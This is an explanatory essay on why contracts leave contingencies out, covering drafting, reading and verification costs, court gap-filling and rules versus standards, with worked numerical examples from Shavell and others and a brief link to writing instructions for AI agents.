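# Why contracts leave contingencies out, and how much to write into instructions for AI agents

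## What happens when a contract does not mention an event

A contract is an agreement about what each party will do, usually later and in circumstances neither can fully predict. Almost every contract leaves out events that would change what the parties want. Lawyers and economists call such a contract incomplete, though they mean different things by the word. Parties leave out some events because drafting takes time and nobody foresees everything. But they also leave out events that any sensible person could foresee and describe in a sentence, and economists still disagree about why.

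The legal economist Steven Shavell gives an example in *On the Writing and the Interpretation of Contracts* (2006). A woman renovating her kitchen asks for an oak floor without qualification. About three percent of the time, she would not want oak. For example, if a shortage delayed delivery by six months, she would prefer another hardwood, perhaps maple. Her contract does not mention shortages.

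The shortage is a contingency, an event that may or may not happen and that changes what the parties would want done. A contract term specifies what the parties are to do in a named event. It is specific if it covers one contingency ("if oak is six months late, lay maple") and general if it covers many. "Lay an oak floor" is a general term with no exceptions, so it covers the shortage and every other contingency.

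A gap is a contingency for which the contract has no term. The kitchen contract has no gap, but it would have one if the owner wrote only something like "if oak is in stock, lay oak." *Economic Analysis of Contract Law* (Shavell 2003) gives the example of a wedding contract under which the photographer brings a video camera if the day is sunny and takes only still pictures if it rains, with no term for a cloudy day.

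A complete contract provides for every contingency, and it may do so with a single general term. A fully detailed contract has a separate term for each contingency, which is hardly possible in practice. Shavell tries a longer version of the kitchen term, which requires oak unless delivery takes more than six months or the price more than doubles. This version still leaves out an insect pest that attacks oak, and the discovery of a new wood that looks almost the same, lasts longer and costs less.

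An event is verifiable if a party can prove it to a court, or to some other outside judge, at acceptable cost. A six-month delay at the timber merchant is easy to prove from the letters about it. A stomach ache is hard to prove, and Shavell points out that a seller whose contract excuses him when he has one will claim to have one whenever he would rather not work. Even if the buyer can see that he is well, this doesn't help her unless she can prove it. Katz (2005), in *Contractual Incompleteness*, explains that economists call an event "observable" if the two parties can see it and "verifiable" if an outsider can establish it.

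### Four ways the shortage can end

Suppose the shortage comes after the old floor is out. The builder has no oak, and the contract has only one line about the floor.

A court may enforce the contract as written. The builder then owes oak, so the owner waits half a year for it or, if he walks away, collects damages (money to compensate her for the breach). This is a poor result for an owner who would rather have maple. But some owners want only oak, and Shavell suggests that parties should be able to mark a term with an "I really mean it" option so that courts enforce it literally. He also cites the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein, who studied how trade associations settle disputes and concluded that commercial parties generally want to avoid interpretation.

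Enforcing a contract as written is less rigid when the remedy is money, because a party can pay damages instead of performing. Shavell imagines a custom desk worth $1,000 to the buyer. A fully detailed contract would require the maker to build it if the cost is below $1,000 and excuse him otherwise. A contract that reads only "make the desk" has no such exception, but if damages for breach are $1,000, the maker will build in exactly the same cases and pay in the others. If damages are $3,000, he will build the desk even at a cost of $2,900, though it is worth only $1,000 to the buyer. Moderate damages can therefore partly substitute for a missing clause.

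Alternatively, a court may supply a term of its own. A person who asks for oak probably wants hardwood rather than tile, so a judge might infer that maple will do. Strictly speaking, the judge would then be overriding a general term in one contingency rather than filling a gap. Where there is a true gap, according to *Incomplete Contracts and the Theory of Contract Design* (Scott and Triantis, 2005), a court can either decline to enforce the contract or fill the gap with a default rule. A default rule is one that a court or the law supplies where the contract has no applicable term, and the parties may replace it with a term of their own.

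*Implied Terms and Interpretation in Contract Law* (Cohen, 1998) takes its example of a default rule from the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute on which American states base their sales law. If the buyer and seller of a load of oak boards don't set a price, the law supplies a reasonable one. If they set a price, that price applies. If they would rather have no contract than a price set by a judge, the court respects that too. Mandatory rules, by contrast, apply whatever the parties write. For example, a court may refuse to enforce a damages clause that it regards as a penalty.

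Judges disagree about how to work out what the parties wanted. Some keep closely to the written words. Others consider the parties' past dealings and the customs of the trade, which may be more accurate but gives the parties more to dispute. Shavell believes that courts override terms or resolve ambiguities far more often than they fill true gaps. This is an informed impression based on a chapter of a standard treatise and reports from practising lawyers, not a count of cases.

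The owner and the builder may also settle the matter themselves by renegotiating, which means changing the agreement after an event has shown that its terms no longer fit. Suppose that getting maple now instead of oak in six months is worth $2,000 to the owner and costs the builder an extra $500. The switch then produces a joint gain of $1,500, and any payment from her to him between $500 and $2,000 leaves both better off. They could not easily have ruled out renegotiation in advance because, as Scott and Triantis note, courts generally do not enforce a promise never to modify a contract. But an owner with no kitchen floor is in a weak position to bargain, and economists call it hold-up when a builder takes advantage of that.

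Often one party simply decides, without haggling. A builder who cannot reach the owner may lay maple and hope that she likes it. Or the contract may already settle who chooses. If it calls for "a hardwood floor, the wood to be the owner's choice", she can choose another wood in a shortage, even though the contract does not mention shortages. *The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) describes this arrangement in long contracts, especially for labour. The longer the contract runs, the harder it is for the buyer to know which of several courses of action she will want the supplier to take, while the supplier may not much mind. So they agree only on the limits of what she can ask for, and she decides the details later. Coase thought that firms arise in this way, when employees agree to follow directions within certain limits in return for a wage.

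The four outcomes affect one another. Most contractual relationships never lead to a dispute, as Katz observes, but people bargain with some idea of what a judge would do. If a judge would hold both sides to oak, the owner must pay the builder at least $500 to get her maple. If a judge would read "oak" as "oak, or a similar hardwood when there is no oak" and keep the price the same, she does not have to pay him extra.

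### Two meanings of "incomplete"

Lawyers call a contract incomplete when it has a gap, so they would not call the kitchen contract incomplete. Economists would, because they use the word for a contract with less detail than the parties would want if detail were free, and the parties would then have added a clause about maple. Scott and Triantis illustrate the difference with a seller who promises to deliver a blue widget on September 1, 2005, for $10,000. They call the contract "obligationally complete" because the promise holds whatever happens. But if the widget turns out to cost more to make than it is worth to the buyer, the two parties would jointly do better without the delivery, and the contract has no term to excuse it.

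Much of the confusion in this literature comes from conflating the two senses. Scott and Triantis argue that a gap costs almost nothing to close, since one broad term will do it, and they find it hard to see why parties would leave a gap. The puzzle is why parties settle for so few specific terms.

Cohen notes that parties could write a catchall clause, which fixes a price that applies however circumstances change, but they do not seem to write catchalls broad enough to make a contract complete. They often promise "best efforts" or "good faith" instead, which leaves a court to work out what those words require. Reading a bare promise as a catchall is itself an interpretation, so a lawyer will want a justification for it.

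An American case of 1887, *Sherwood v. Walker*, supports his point. The parties agreed on the sale of a cow, Rose 2d of Aberlone, which seemed to be barren. The contract did not provide for the possibility that she was fertile, which she was. As Katz reads the opinions, the judges disagreed about whether the contract was incomplete. The majority thought that the parties had simply not considered the possibility. The dissenting judge thought that the buyer, at least, understood that he was taking a gamble, in which case nothing was missing from the contract.

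### Leaving an event out on purpose

Contract law and the economics of contract developed mostly apart, according to *Contracts between Legal Persons* (Kornhauser and MacLeod, 2010). The economic work goes back to Coase, who asked why firms exist if markets coordinate production so well. He answered that using a market has costs, because people have to find out the prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange.

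Oliver Williamson added that people try to plan sensibly but cannot foresee or think through everything that might happen. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), he doubted that he would have taken up the work without his training at Carnegie, which combined economics with the study of organizations. Shavell credits a 1985 book by Williamson with an early statement of the now usual explanation for gaps in contracts, which is that many events are hard to anticipate or describe and leaving out details saves effort.

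Formal models appeared in the same period. Shavell (1981), in *On the Design of Contracts and Remedies for Breach*, first worked out what a complete contract would contain under uncertainty, then examined contracts that are incomplete because it is difficult to provide for contingencies. Later models included a cost for each added clause, or represented what one party might learn from the other's proposal.

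This work supports the idea of rational incompleteness, that parties can be better off leaving an event out of a contract even when they could have included it. Shavell's photographer, for example, might have a car accident on the way to the wedding. The couple and the photographer might have to spend fifteen minutes agreeing on a term for an event that will almost surely not happen. Leaving an event out also does less harm when what happens without a term for it is tolerable. A sensible judge, moderate damages or a phone call between owner and builder may lead to roughly the same result as a longer contract.

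The claim does not imply that every omission is wise, and Katz points out that parties often leave matters open without realising it. A worse difficulty is that anyone can invent a cost after the fact to excuse any missing clause. The claim has content only if it helps to predict which clauses will be missing, and drafting costs alone do not predict this very well.

Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2013), in *More is Less*, point to contingencies that contracts leave out even though they are relevant, easy to describe and easy to verify. Many contracts state a price but not what a party owes if it backs out. Few employers tie wages to how well their industry is doing, although this might prevent layoffs. The two economists also knew of no evidence that lenders and borrowers were hurrying to link debts to the state of the economy after the financial crisis, though one might have expected them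 to. If these omissions are rational, there must be some reason for them other than saving legal fees.

A drafter who thinks of a possible event must decide whether a clause is worth adding, given how likely the event is and how much harm silence would do. The clause could be specific or general, or the parties could leave the matter to later bargaining or agree now on who will decide it. The drafter must also judge how long to keep looking for other events. Because the other party will read the draft, the drafter must consider what a proposed clause reveals and whether more clauses will damage trust or make later bargaining harder. Real contracts provide some evidence of how people make these decisions. Anyone who writes instructions for an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, now faces most of the same decisions, but the drawbacks of including an instruction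 or leaving it out differ from those in contracts.

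## Working out whether a clause is worth its cost

The parties pay for a clause when they write it, but it helps them only if the event it covers occurs. They should therefore include it if the probability of the event times the gain from having the clause when the event occurs is greater than the cost of the clause.

Suppose a clause costs $500 in the time of the parties and their lawyers. It covers an event that has a 10 percent chance of happening, and if the event happens, the clause leaves the parties $20,000 better off in total. The clause is worth $2,000 on average, so they should write it. Another clause also costs $500 and would save them $100,000, but its event has only a 0.1 percent chance of happening. That clause is worth $100 on average, so they should leave it out, even though the possible saving is five times as large.

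The answer changes if a company can use the second clause in 1,000 contracts. The cost is then 50 cents per contract, while the clause is still worth $100 in each, so it pays for itself after five contracts. This helps to explain why a hotel or a telephone company has pages of terms, while two people making a single deal may write a paragraph. Eggleston, Posner and Zeckhauser (2000), in *The Design and Interpretation of Contracts*, add that most customers can be reassured by assuming that more careful customers have read the terms and found them acceptable. But the cost is 50 cents only if nobody has to read or negotiate the clause again for each contract.

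The gain in this calculation is the total for both sides, because they can share it by adjusting the price. If a clause saves the buyer $20,000 and costs the seller $5,000, it is worth $15,000 to them together, and the buyer can pay the seller a higher price to accept it.

### What would happen without the clause

Drafters can easily overstate a clause's value by assuming that leaving it out would lead to disaster. In the kitchen example, switching from oak to maple in a shortage produced a joint gain of $1,500. Suppose the chance of a shortage is 3 percent. If the owner would otherwise be stuck with oak, a clause about maple is worth $45. But she and the builder would probably agree on maple over the telephone. If that call costs them $200 in time and irritation, the clause saves only $200 in a shortage, so it is worth $6.

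Damages also reduce the gain from a clause, because they can partly take its place, as Shavell argued in *Damage Measures for Breach of Contract* (1980). In his 1981 paper, Shavell worked out which contingencies are still worth a term of their own. In slightly simplified form, the parties should provide for an event if

*c* < *p* × [max(*x*, *y* − *v*) − *z*]

Here *c* is the cost of including the term and *p* is the probability of the event. The joint value of the deal after the event is *x* if the contract requires the seller to perform, *y* if it excuses him, and *z* if it has no term for the event. The cost of proving the event is *v*, which counts only against *y* because, in Shavell's model, the buyer checks the seller's story only when the contract would excuse him. The "max" means that the parties choose the better of the two possible terms.

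The custom desk is worth $1,000 to the buyer. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the cost of making it rises to $3,000, and that proving this would cost $400. If a court would force the maker to build the desk anyway, the parties jointly lose $2,000 when costs rise. With a term that excuses him, they lose only the $400. The term therefore saves them $1,600 if costs rise, and a 10 percent chance of that saving is worth $160 when they sign the contract.

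If the court would instead award damages of $1,000, the maker will pay them rather than build, even without the term. The payment moves money from him to the buyer, so the parties lose nothing jointly, leaving aside the cost of collecting it. Adding the term would only add the $400 cost of proof, so they should leave it out even if a lawyer offers to draft it for free.

This arithmetic assumes that the parties care only about average outcomes. Shavell found that the same factors matter when the parties dislike risk, but no simple formula then determines which events to include. An event with one chance in a thousand may well deserve a clause if it would bankrupt one of the parties.

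### A fixed cost for each distinction

In *Costly Contract Contingencies*, Dye (1985) included the cost of contingencies in a model of a whole market. He compared an equilibrium with only spot trading, where people buy at the current price, with one where they also sign contracts in advance. He also examined how the cost of contracting affects the contracts that producers and consumers choose.

*The Theory of Contracts* (Hart and Holmström, 1987) explains how he measured this cost. Suppose a manufacturer buys an input, and his ideal quantity depends on the price of his own product. A contract for 5 units at every price costs nothing extra, but one for 5 units when the price is 8 or less and 10 units when it is higher costs a fixed amount *c*. Each further quantity adds another *c*, so a contract with *n* different quantities costs (*n* − 1)*c*.

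Suppose that four prices are equally likely and that the ideal quantities are 2, 4, 8 and 10 units. Trading the wrong quantity costs the parties $100 times the square of the error. If the contract has a single quantity, the best choice is 6 units and the average loss is $1,000. With 3 units at the two lower prices and 9 at the two higher ones, the average loss falls to $100. If *c* is $200, the second quantity is worth its cost because it saves $900. A third would save only another $50, so the parties stop at two.

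Under these assumptions, parties divide the future into a few rough categories and accept small errors within each. Eggleston and colleagues think real contracts look much like this.

Hart and Holmström agree that such costs are real but object to the way Dye measured them. For example, a contract could set the quantity equal to the square root of the price. This takes one line to write, but if the price can take any value, it produces infinitely many quantities and so has an infinite cost on Dye's measure. The same is true of a clause that raises wages in line with prices. Yet real contracts include index clauses like this. Hart and Holmström cite Paul Joskow's 1985 study of contracts between power stations and nearby coal mines, some of which ran for fifty years and had formulas linking the price of coal to costs and to the prices of substitutes. Dye's measure also does not give the cost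 of an indirect solution, such as letting the buyer order any quantity at a fixed price per unit.

Hart and Holmström suggest that describing an event may cost more than writing down what to do about it. What the parties want may depend on demand, technology and rival firms' behaviour all at once, and describing each combination well enough for a judge to recognise it may be prohibitively expensive. Counting contingencies is a reasonable way to estimate the cost if no formula fits and the contract has to be a list of "if this, then that" statements. But the count is badly misleading when a formula does fit, because one good index can deal with thousands of contingencies. A drafter should therefore ask what the actual wording would cost.

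### Bargaining over the wording

The $500 in the first example covers several costs. Hart and Holmström list four: the costs of anticipating events, agreeing on what to do about them, and writing the term clearly enough for a court to enforce, plus the legal cost of enforcing it. Copying a clause from an old contract saves most of the writing, but the other party may still want to argue about what it provides.

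Eggleston and colleagues give the example of the Suez Canal's closure, which greatly increased the cost of shipping goods between East Asia and the West under existing contracts. Those contracts had no term for a closure. The parties might have included one if they had spent enough on thinking about unlikely events, but they would also have had to pay for considering all the others.

The people who draft a contract do not always bear these costs. Lawyers may regard covering many contingencies as a professional duty, and Eggleston and colleagues point out that lawyers may also earn more from a complicated contract. They may worry less than their clients about whether the other side will sign. A lawyer can therefore have good reason to add a clause that is not worth its cost to the client.

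### The cost of reading a clause

The other party has to understand a clause before agreeing to it. Rasmusen (2001), in *Explaining Incomplete Contracts as the Result of Contract-Reading Costs*, argues that the cost of understanding a clause matters as much as the cost of writing it. In one of his examples, Smith has sold Jones a load of lumber and offers to deliver it for another $50. If Jones would have to pay someone else $80, both men gain from the offer. If he could get it delivered for $30, only Smith gains. Jones has to work out which is true. A company buying another company has to do the same for every clause the seller proposes, at far greater expense.

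In Rasmusen's model, one party can propose a clause that is either sincere (it benefits both sides) or misleading (it benefits the proposer and harms the other party). The other party can accept it unread, reject it unread, or spend effort reading it before deciding. Courts enforce whatever the two sign.

Suppose a proposer can write a sincere clause or a misleading one, and either costs him $100 to write. A sincere clause brings each party $1,000. A misleading one brings the proposer $2,000 and costs the reader $4,000. Reading a clause costs her $400. If she accepted everything unread, the proposer would always send a misleading clause. If she read everything, he would never send one, so she would waste $400 each time.

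Rasmusen shows that there is an equilibrium (neither party can do better by changing course alone) in which both behave unpredictably. With these numbers, the proposer is sincere 90 percent of the time and the reader checks half of what he sends. Their average joint gain is $1,400, compared with $1,900 if she could trust him. Reading accounts for $200 of the difference and misleading clauses for the other $300.

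There is also a worse equilibrium, in which the reader rejects every clause unread, so the proposer never writes one. If the reader thinks a proposed clause has less than a 40 percent chance of being sincere, it isn't worth paying $400 to read it, because a sincere clause would bring her only $1,000. Accepting it unread would be even worse. The parties lose the whole $1,900 because of a $400 reading cost. If reading costs more than $800, this is the only equilibrium.

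A proposer with a reputation for honesty can avoid the problem, since nobody needs to check his clauses. A reader's reputation for care also helps. Rasmusen concludes that a company's lawyers may earn their salaries without ever finding a flaw in a contract, because they deter the other side from inserting one. Default rules also save reading, because the parties don't have to examine a term that the law already supplies. Standard forms save more drafting time than reading time, because the reader still has to check whether someone has slipped in an unusual clause.

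Rasmusen gets similar results without deliberate deceit, when each proposer has only one kind of clause and decides only whether to offer it. The model shows how a clause can be missing even though it would benefit both sides and cost almost nothing to write, but it is less helpful for predicting when this will happen. The equilibrium in which nobody proposes a clause exists at any reading cost, and Rasmusen accepts that the outcome may depend on what the parties expect of each other. He suggests that mistrust keeps wasteful work rules in union contracts, such as rules requiring twice the crew a train needs. This is plausible, but he offers no data to separate it from other explanations.

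### Proving that the event happened

A clause may be easy to write and read but useless because nobody can prove that the event it covers occurred. Eggleston and colleagues give an example in which a seller can supply a normal or a premium widget, and widgets are equally likely to be cheap or expensive to make. The normal version produces a joint gain of $2 in either case. The premium version produces $1 if widgets are cheap to make and $5 if they are expensive.

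The ideal contract would require a normal widget when costs are low and a premium one when they are high, for an average gain of $3.50. If a court cannot tell whether costs are high, the best single instruction is to always supply the premium widget, for an average gain of $3.

The buyer can't replace a clause that depends on the seller's costs by offering a surcharge for the premium version and letting the seller choose. The premium version costs the seller $5 extra to make when costs are high and $3 extra when they are low, so a surcharge large enough to get it when it is worth having will also get it when it is not. The clause is therefore worth 50 cents per widget, and the parties should write it only if an auditor could establish the seller's costs for less than that.

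### Other reasons to keep a contract simple

Eggleston and colleagues include in a contract's complexity the number of contingencies, how much the payments vary, and the mental effort of understanding it. One of the researchers hired an architect, Jim, for a renovation. Jim estimated that the job would take 100 hours and offered to work for $60 an hour or a fixed $6,000, a percentage of the expected construction cost. An hourly rate encourages an architect to do too much, while a fixed price encourages him to do too little. They settled on $1,500 plus $45 an hour, which comes to the same total for 100 hours. The arrangement worked well, especially when extra jobs came up, such as installing a kitchen fan.

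Jim never used the contract again because he thought it was too complicated for his clients. When the same author hired him to remodel two bathrooms, they agreed on an hourly rate. This is only one architect, but that first contract had just two numbers and no contingencies.

A clause can also distort what people do. Suppose a firm wants its machinery repaired quickly and carefully but can measure only speed. If it pays a bonus for speed, it may get fast and careless repairs. A fixed fee may work better, no matter how easy the bonus clause is to write. Eggleston and colleagues take this argument from a model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which rewarding one task draws effort away from others that are harder to measure.

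Employers have other reasons to avoid tailoring terms to each person. When contracts are complicated and differ from person to person, employees struggle to tell whether the employer is keeping its promises to everyone. They may also stop cooperating if their pay depends on outperforming each other.

These reasons are sensible, but each one broadens the meaning of "cost". If it includes confusion, suspicion and bad incentives as well as legal fees, almost any missing clause will count as too costly. *Endogenous Incomplete Contracts* makes a related complaint that, in much of the formal literature, economists assume some cost prevents complete contracts without modeling that cost or working out how it affects the contract people sign.

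### Easy clauses that people still leave out

Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart direct their criticism at Shavell and Dye in particular. They argue that breach of contract is often not very unlikely, and that it is not very difficult to describe. They also note that few contracts in 2020 had a clause about a pandemic. A pandemic may have seemed too improbable to bother with beforehand, but it plainly did not afterwards, and they think that parties could define one in a way that a court could apply. Yet they have seen no evidence of a rush to add pandemic clauses, or to link debts to financial crises.

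The cost theory explains well why a contract might not specify damages for breach. A court will award damages anyway, so a clause is worth only the improvement over what the court would award. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart also accept that sophisticated parties often set damages in advance. This fits the theory if those parties have more money at stake or can reuse the clause.

Shavell notes that contract law or trade custom may already excuse a party after an act of God, which makes a special clause less valuable. This may help explain why some contracts don't mention pandemics. But an excuse may be a poor substitute for a clause that shares the loss or sets a later delivery date, so this explains some missing clauses better than others.

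It is much harder to explain why debt contracts leave out financial crises. Suppose that a crisis has a 2 percent chance of starting in any year, and that reducing a borrower's payments during one would prevent a default and save the borrower and bank a combined $20,000. Over a ten-year loan, the chance of at least one crisis is about 18 percent, so a clause that reduces payments in a crisis is worth more than $3,600. A bank that uses the same form for thousands of loans could draft the clause for a few cents per loan. Renegotiation is a weak substitute if thousands of borrowers get into trouble in the same month. These numbers are invented, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor before drafting costs could explain the omission.

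The effort of reading a clause might explain some of the omissions, because a borrower may suspect that the bank has chosen an index that favours the bank. However, a clause tied to a published unemployment rate takes both sides only a minute to read. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart propose another reason for leaving clauses out, which is that a clause for one event can give the parties more to quarrel about when another event occurs. Their evidence on omitted clauses is limited, since they do not count how many contracts had such clauses before and after a crisis. But if the omissions are as common as they believe, the cost of writing a clause and proving that its event occurred cannot fully explain them.

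## Choosing between a specific term, a general term and silence

The parties can cover an event with a specific term, cover it with a general term, or leave a gap. The best choice depends on how courts read contracts, because a short contract may work well if a sensible judge will interpret it. Shavell built his 2006 model to study drafting and interpretation together.

### A model with four materials

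In the model, each contingency has a probability, and each possible act gives the parties a joint payoff in that contingency. A contract lists events and the act the parties want in each. Every term costs the same amount to write. A "method of interpretation" is the rule by which courts turn the written contract into the one they enforce. The parties know this rule, so they choose the wording that will be worth most to them after interpretation, minus the cost of writing it. Shavell assumes that both parties have the same information, that courts can tell which event occurred, and that nobody renegotiates.

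In his main example, a seller can make a product from material A, B, C or D. There is an 80 percent chance that everything goes normally and a 20 percent chance of a problem. These are the joint payoffs, with Shavell's units read as hundreds of dollars:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | $1,500 | $900 | $1,800 | $2,200 |
| Problem | $600 | $400 | $1,200 | $800 |

The parties would ideally use D normally and C if there is a problem. Suppose that courts enforce the terms below as written and fill any gap with A. The average value of each contract, after writing costs, is then:

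| Contract | $20 per term | $200 per term | $700 per term |
|---|---|---|---|
| D normally, C in a problem | $1,960 | $1,600 | $600 |
| Always D | $1,900 | $1,720 | $1,220 |
| D normally, and a gap | $1,860 | $1,680 | $1,180 |
| No terms | $1,320 | $1,320 | $1,320 |

Switching from D to C is worth $400 when there is a problem, or $80 on average, so two specific terms are best if each costs less than $80 to write. If a term costs between $80 and $600, the single general term "always D" is best. Above $600, the parties should write nothing about materials and accept A.

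The gap in the third contract becomes attractive if the court would fill it well. Suppose A were worth $1,400 when a problem arose, making it the ideal material in that case. The parties would then write a term only for the normal case, because a second term would cost money without changing what the court does.

A gap can be best even when the court will fill it badly. Suppose that when there is a problem, B is worth $900, A is still worth $600, and C and D are worth only $200. "Always D" is now a poor choice. Adding a term for B would gain $300 when there is a problem, or $60 on average, which is less than the $200 cost of writing it. The parties should specify D for the normal case and accept A, which the court will impose, when there is a problem.

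### How courts should fill gaps

Shavell proves that some method of interpretation is always better than literal enforcement, under which courts never fill gaps. If courts fill a gap with the act that some parties' written term requires, those parties can leave the term out and get the same result without paying to write it. Everyone else can write the same contract as before, so nobody is worse off. In the example, if courts filled gaps with D, the parties could write nothing and have $1,920, instead of the $1,720 they have after paying $200 to write "always D".

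The proof assumes that interpretation costs nothing and that everyone knows the rule in advance. Shavell accepts that literal enforcement may be better if interpretation is costly.

Courts also have to choose one rule for parties who want different things. Suppose that 70 percent of parties want outcome A when a certain problem arises, 30 percent want B, and writing a term costs $200. If getting the outcome they want is worth more than $200 to them, parties who dislike the court's rule will write their own term. Filling gaps with A then makes 30 percent of parties pay $200, an average of $60 per contract, compared with $140 if the court fills gaps with B. The court should therefore choose the outcome most parties want.

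The answer may change if neither group would find a term worth writing. Suppose that when a problem arises, the right material is worth an extra $100 to parties who want A and an extra $500 to those who want B. A problem has a 20 percent chance of arising, so the wrong material costs the first group an average of $20 per contract and the second $100. Averaged over all contracts, filling gaps with A costs $30 and filling them with B costs $14, so B is the better rule even though most parties would prefer A.

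A judge can't tell whether a rule for filling gaps is good by checking that it suits the parties who leave them. If courts fill gaps the way a minority of parties wants, and terms are cheap to write, the majority will write their own terms and only the minority will leave gaps. The rule then suits everyone who leaves a gap, but most parties are paying to write terms that a different rule would have made unnecessary.

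### When a court should depart from the written words

Shavell concludes that courts should sometimes override a general term even when its meaning is clear. Parties often write "always C" because it takes little effort to write and is usually right, though they would not want C in every event.

Suppose many pairs of parties write this term. When a problem arises, some pairs would gain $200 if the court substituted B, and the rest would lose $800. If the court can't tell them apart, it should substitute B only if more than 80 percent would gain. Shavell shows more generally that under the best method of interpretation, courts give a term the meaning that is best on average for the parties who write it.

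Suppose that 90 percent would gain from substituting B. The substitution improves the average result by $100, but the other 10 percent lose $800 when a problem occurs, or $160 on average. They would not pay $200 for a separate term to prevent that loss, so they may write "always C" anyway and accept the court's mistake.

They could avoid it with the "I really mean it" option, if courts respected the phrase and it cost almost nothing to add. In Shavell's model, this option can only help, because those who truly want C would get it and everyone else would still benefit when courts substitute B.

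In practice, courts restrict the parties' ability to rule out interpretation. Shavell suggests this may make sense when one party knows less than the other. His example is a borrower who takes a mortgage with no cap on its interest rate because he underestimates how far rates could rise. If he also signs a clause that forbids interpretation, a court can't protect him from an extreme increase.

A specific term gives a court much less reason to depart from the words, because the parties took the trouble to say what they wanted in exactly that event. Shavell proves that courts should enforce specific terms as written if they read each term separately. There can be odd exceptions if courts use one term to help interpret another. In his example, one type of party writes "B" for the first contingency as a code for a longer contract, and the court correctly infers that they want A in the first contingency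 and E in the second. Shavell doubts that this would often matter, because parties usually have other ways to indicate what they want.

A bigger limitation is that truly specific terms hardly exist, as the longer version of the oak clause shows. Courts could therefore have grounds to question almost any term. Shavell warns readers not to treat his simplified model as an endorsement of activist judges.

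### Waiting until the event happens

Shavell also considers courts that hear evidence from outside the contract. He assumes this evidence shows exactly what the parties would have wanted, but costs more to present than a term costs to write.

If a specific term costs $200 to write and the evidence costs $5,000 to present, the parties should leave the term out when the event has less than a 4 percent chance of happening, because the expected cost of the evidence is then less than $200. If the event does happen, the evidence is worth presenting only if the wrong act would cost them more than $5,000.

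Katz gives a similar example about a cyberattack that shuts down electronic payments. If a clause covering the attack would cost $500 in lawyers' fees and litigating without it would cost $500,000, the clause is worth writing only when the chance of such an attack is greater than one in a thousand.

Shavell thinks the parties should decide in advance when a court will hear outside evidence, because the court doesn't know how much is at stake for them. But they don't pay the court's own costs, so they might ask it to hear too much evidence. In practice, such evidence is also far from perfect.

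### Fixed instructions and open ones

Shavell assumes that every term costs the same to write, but an act may be easy to describe when the event that calls for it is not. *Costly Contracting in a Long-Term Relationship* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2003) allows for this by making the cost of a contract proportional to how much detail it uses to describe both events and behaviour.

Contracts can be incomplete in two ways. Under rigidity, the contract requires the same act whether or not a relevant event occurs. Under discretion, the contract doesn't specify the act closely enough, so whoever performs it can choose what to do.

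Suppose a greenhouse owner hires a caretaker for 100 nights. Heating the greenhouse produces a joint gain of $2 on a cold night and a joint loss of $1 on a warm one. Without an instruction, the caretaker will not heat it. Describing the heating costs $20, and defining a cold night clearly enough to prevent arguments costs another $30.

If 90 nights are cold, the best instruction is to heat the greenhouse every night. This wastes $10 of fuel on the warm nights but avoids the $30 cost of defining "cold". The contract is then worth $150 after writing costs, compared with $130 for one that limits heating to cold nights.

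If only 50 nights are cold, the definition is worth its cost, because heating on cold nights produces $50 after writing costs, while heating every night produces $30. If only 15 nights are cold, either instruction costs more than it gains, so the owner should say nothing and let the caretaker sleep.

A rigid instruction therefore makes sense when exceptions are rare or do little harm. It's better to leave the choice to the person doing the task when the task isn't important enough to justify an instruction, or when that person would choose well anyway. For example, a caretaker who owned half the plants wouldn't need to be told what to do about the cold.

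The choice also depends on how much it costs to describe events relative to acts. If the owner could define a cold night for $5 by referring to a thermostat, a contract that limits heating to cold nights would be best in all three cases. Counting the cost of the words avoids part of Hart and Holmström's objection to Dye, because a short phrase can cover a huge number of possible nights.

In a longer relationship, the parties don't have to write every exception at the start. Battigalli and Maggi find that the best plan may be a fixed default contract that the parties amend as circumstances change. The owner could begin with "heat every night" and add an exception in spring.

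### Precise terms and vague ones

A general term can be precise or vague. "Always use D" is precise, while "use a suitable material" covers just as many events but leaves someone to decide later what is suitable. Lawyers call precise terms rules and vague ones standards.

*Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (Scott and Triantis, 2006) treats the choice between a precise term and a vague one as a choice about when to do the work. The parties spend more on drafting a precise term (the "front end"). A vague term is quicker to agree on but leaves more work for a court if there is a dispute (the "back end").

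Scott and Triantis give the example of a contract for a widget. If it requires a widget weighing ten pounds, a court only has to decide which evidence of its weight to believe. If it requires a widget of "merchantable quality", roughly one good enough to sell as an ordinary widget, the court must first decide what counts as evidence of quality. Weight and many other features might be relevant. They call such measures of quality "proxies".

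If the parties leave the proxies to a court, the court has to consider only what actually happened. Parties who never quarrel, or who settle, avoid most of the cost, whereas defining quality in advance adds to the cost of every contract.

Scott and Triantis complain that scholars tend to study the obstacles either to drafting a contract or to resolving disputes over it, and assume that the other stage runs smoothly. They name the judge Richard Posner as an exception. A drafter who considers both stages would multiply the cost of a dispute by the chance of having one, then add the cost of drafting. The cost of a dispute includes the harm from wrong decisions as well as legal fees.

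Suppose it costs $6,000 to negotiate a precise description of quality and $500 to agree on "merchantable quality". There is a 5 percent chance of a dispute either way. Litigation costs $20,000 with the precise term and $60,000 with the vague one. Under the vague term, the court also has a 30 percent chance of making a mistake that costs the parties $100,000. The precise term costs $7,000 on average and the vague term costs $5,000, so the vague term is better. But if the chance of a dispute rises to 10 percent, the precise term costs $8,000 on average and the vague term costs $9,500, so the parties should pay for precision.

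This example assumes that the precise term always gives the right answer, but a widget may weigh exactly ten pounds and still be useless. Scott and Triantis therefore expect parties to use precise terms when the same proxy will work well whatever happens, and vague ones when the best proxy depends on later events. A court also has the benefit of hindsight, while the parties may understand their business better than any judge could. For example, they may set damages in advance because they can estimate their losses better than a court could from market prices.

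The argument adapts earlier work on legislation. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared rules, which lawmakers spell out before people act, with standards, which courts give content to afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. As Scott and Triantis summarize his view, standards are more suitable when a rule would have to cover many different circumstances, because spelling out such a rule is expensive.

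Contracting parties can change how their disputes will be resolved, which people subject to legislation usually can't do. They can choose arbitration or specify who has to prove what. If this makes disputes cheaper, they can rely more on vague terms and spend less on drafting.

Scott and Triantis are fairly confident that commercial parties will arrive at an efficient mix, partly because each lawyer represents one party and probably knows its circumstances well. Thomas (2023), in *Rational Contract Design*, is less convinced. He writes that academics have long accepted the comparison between front-end and back-end costs, but practising lawyers have hardly heard of it. He also argues that the comparison leaves out how negotiations typically work.

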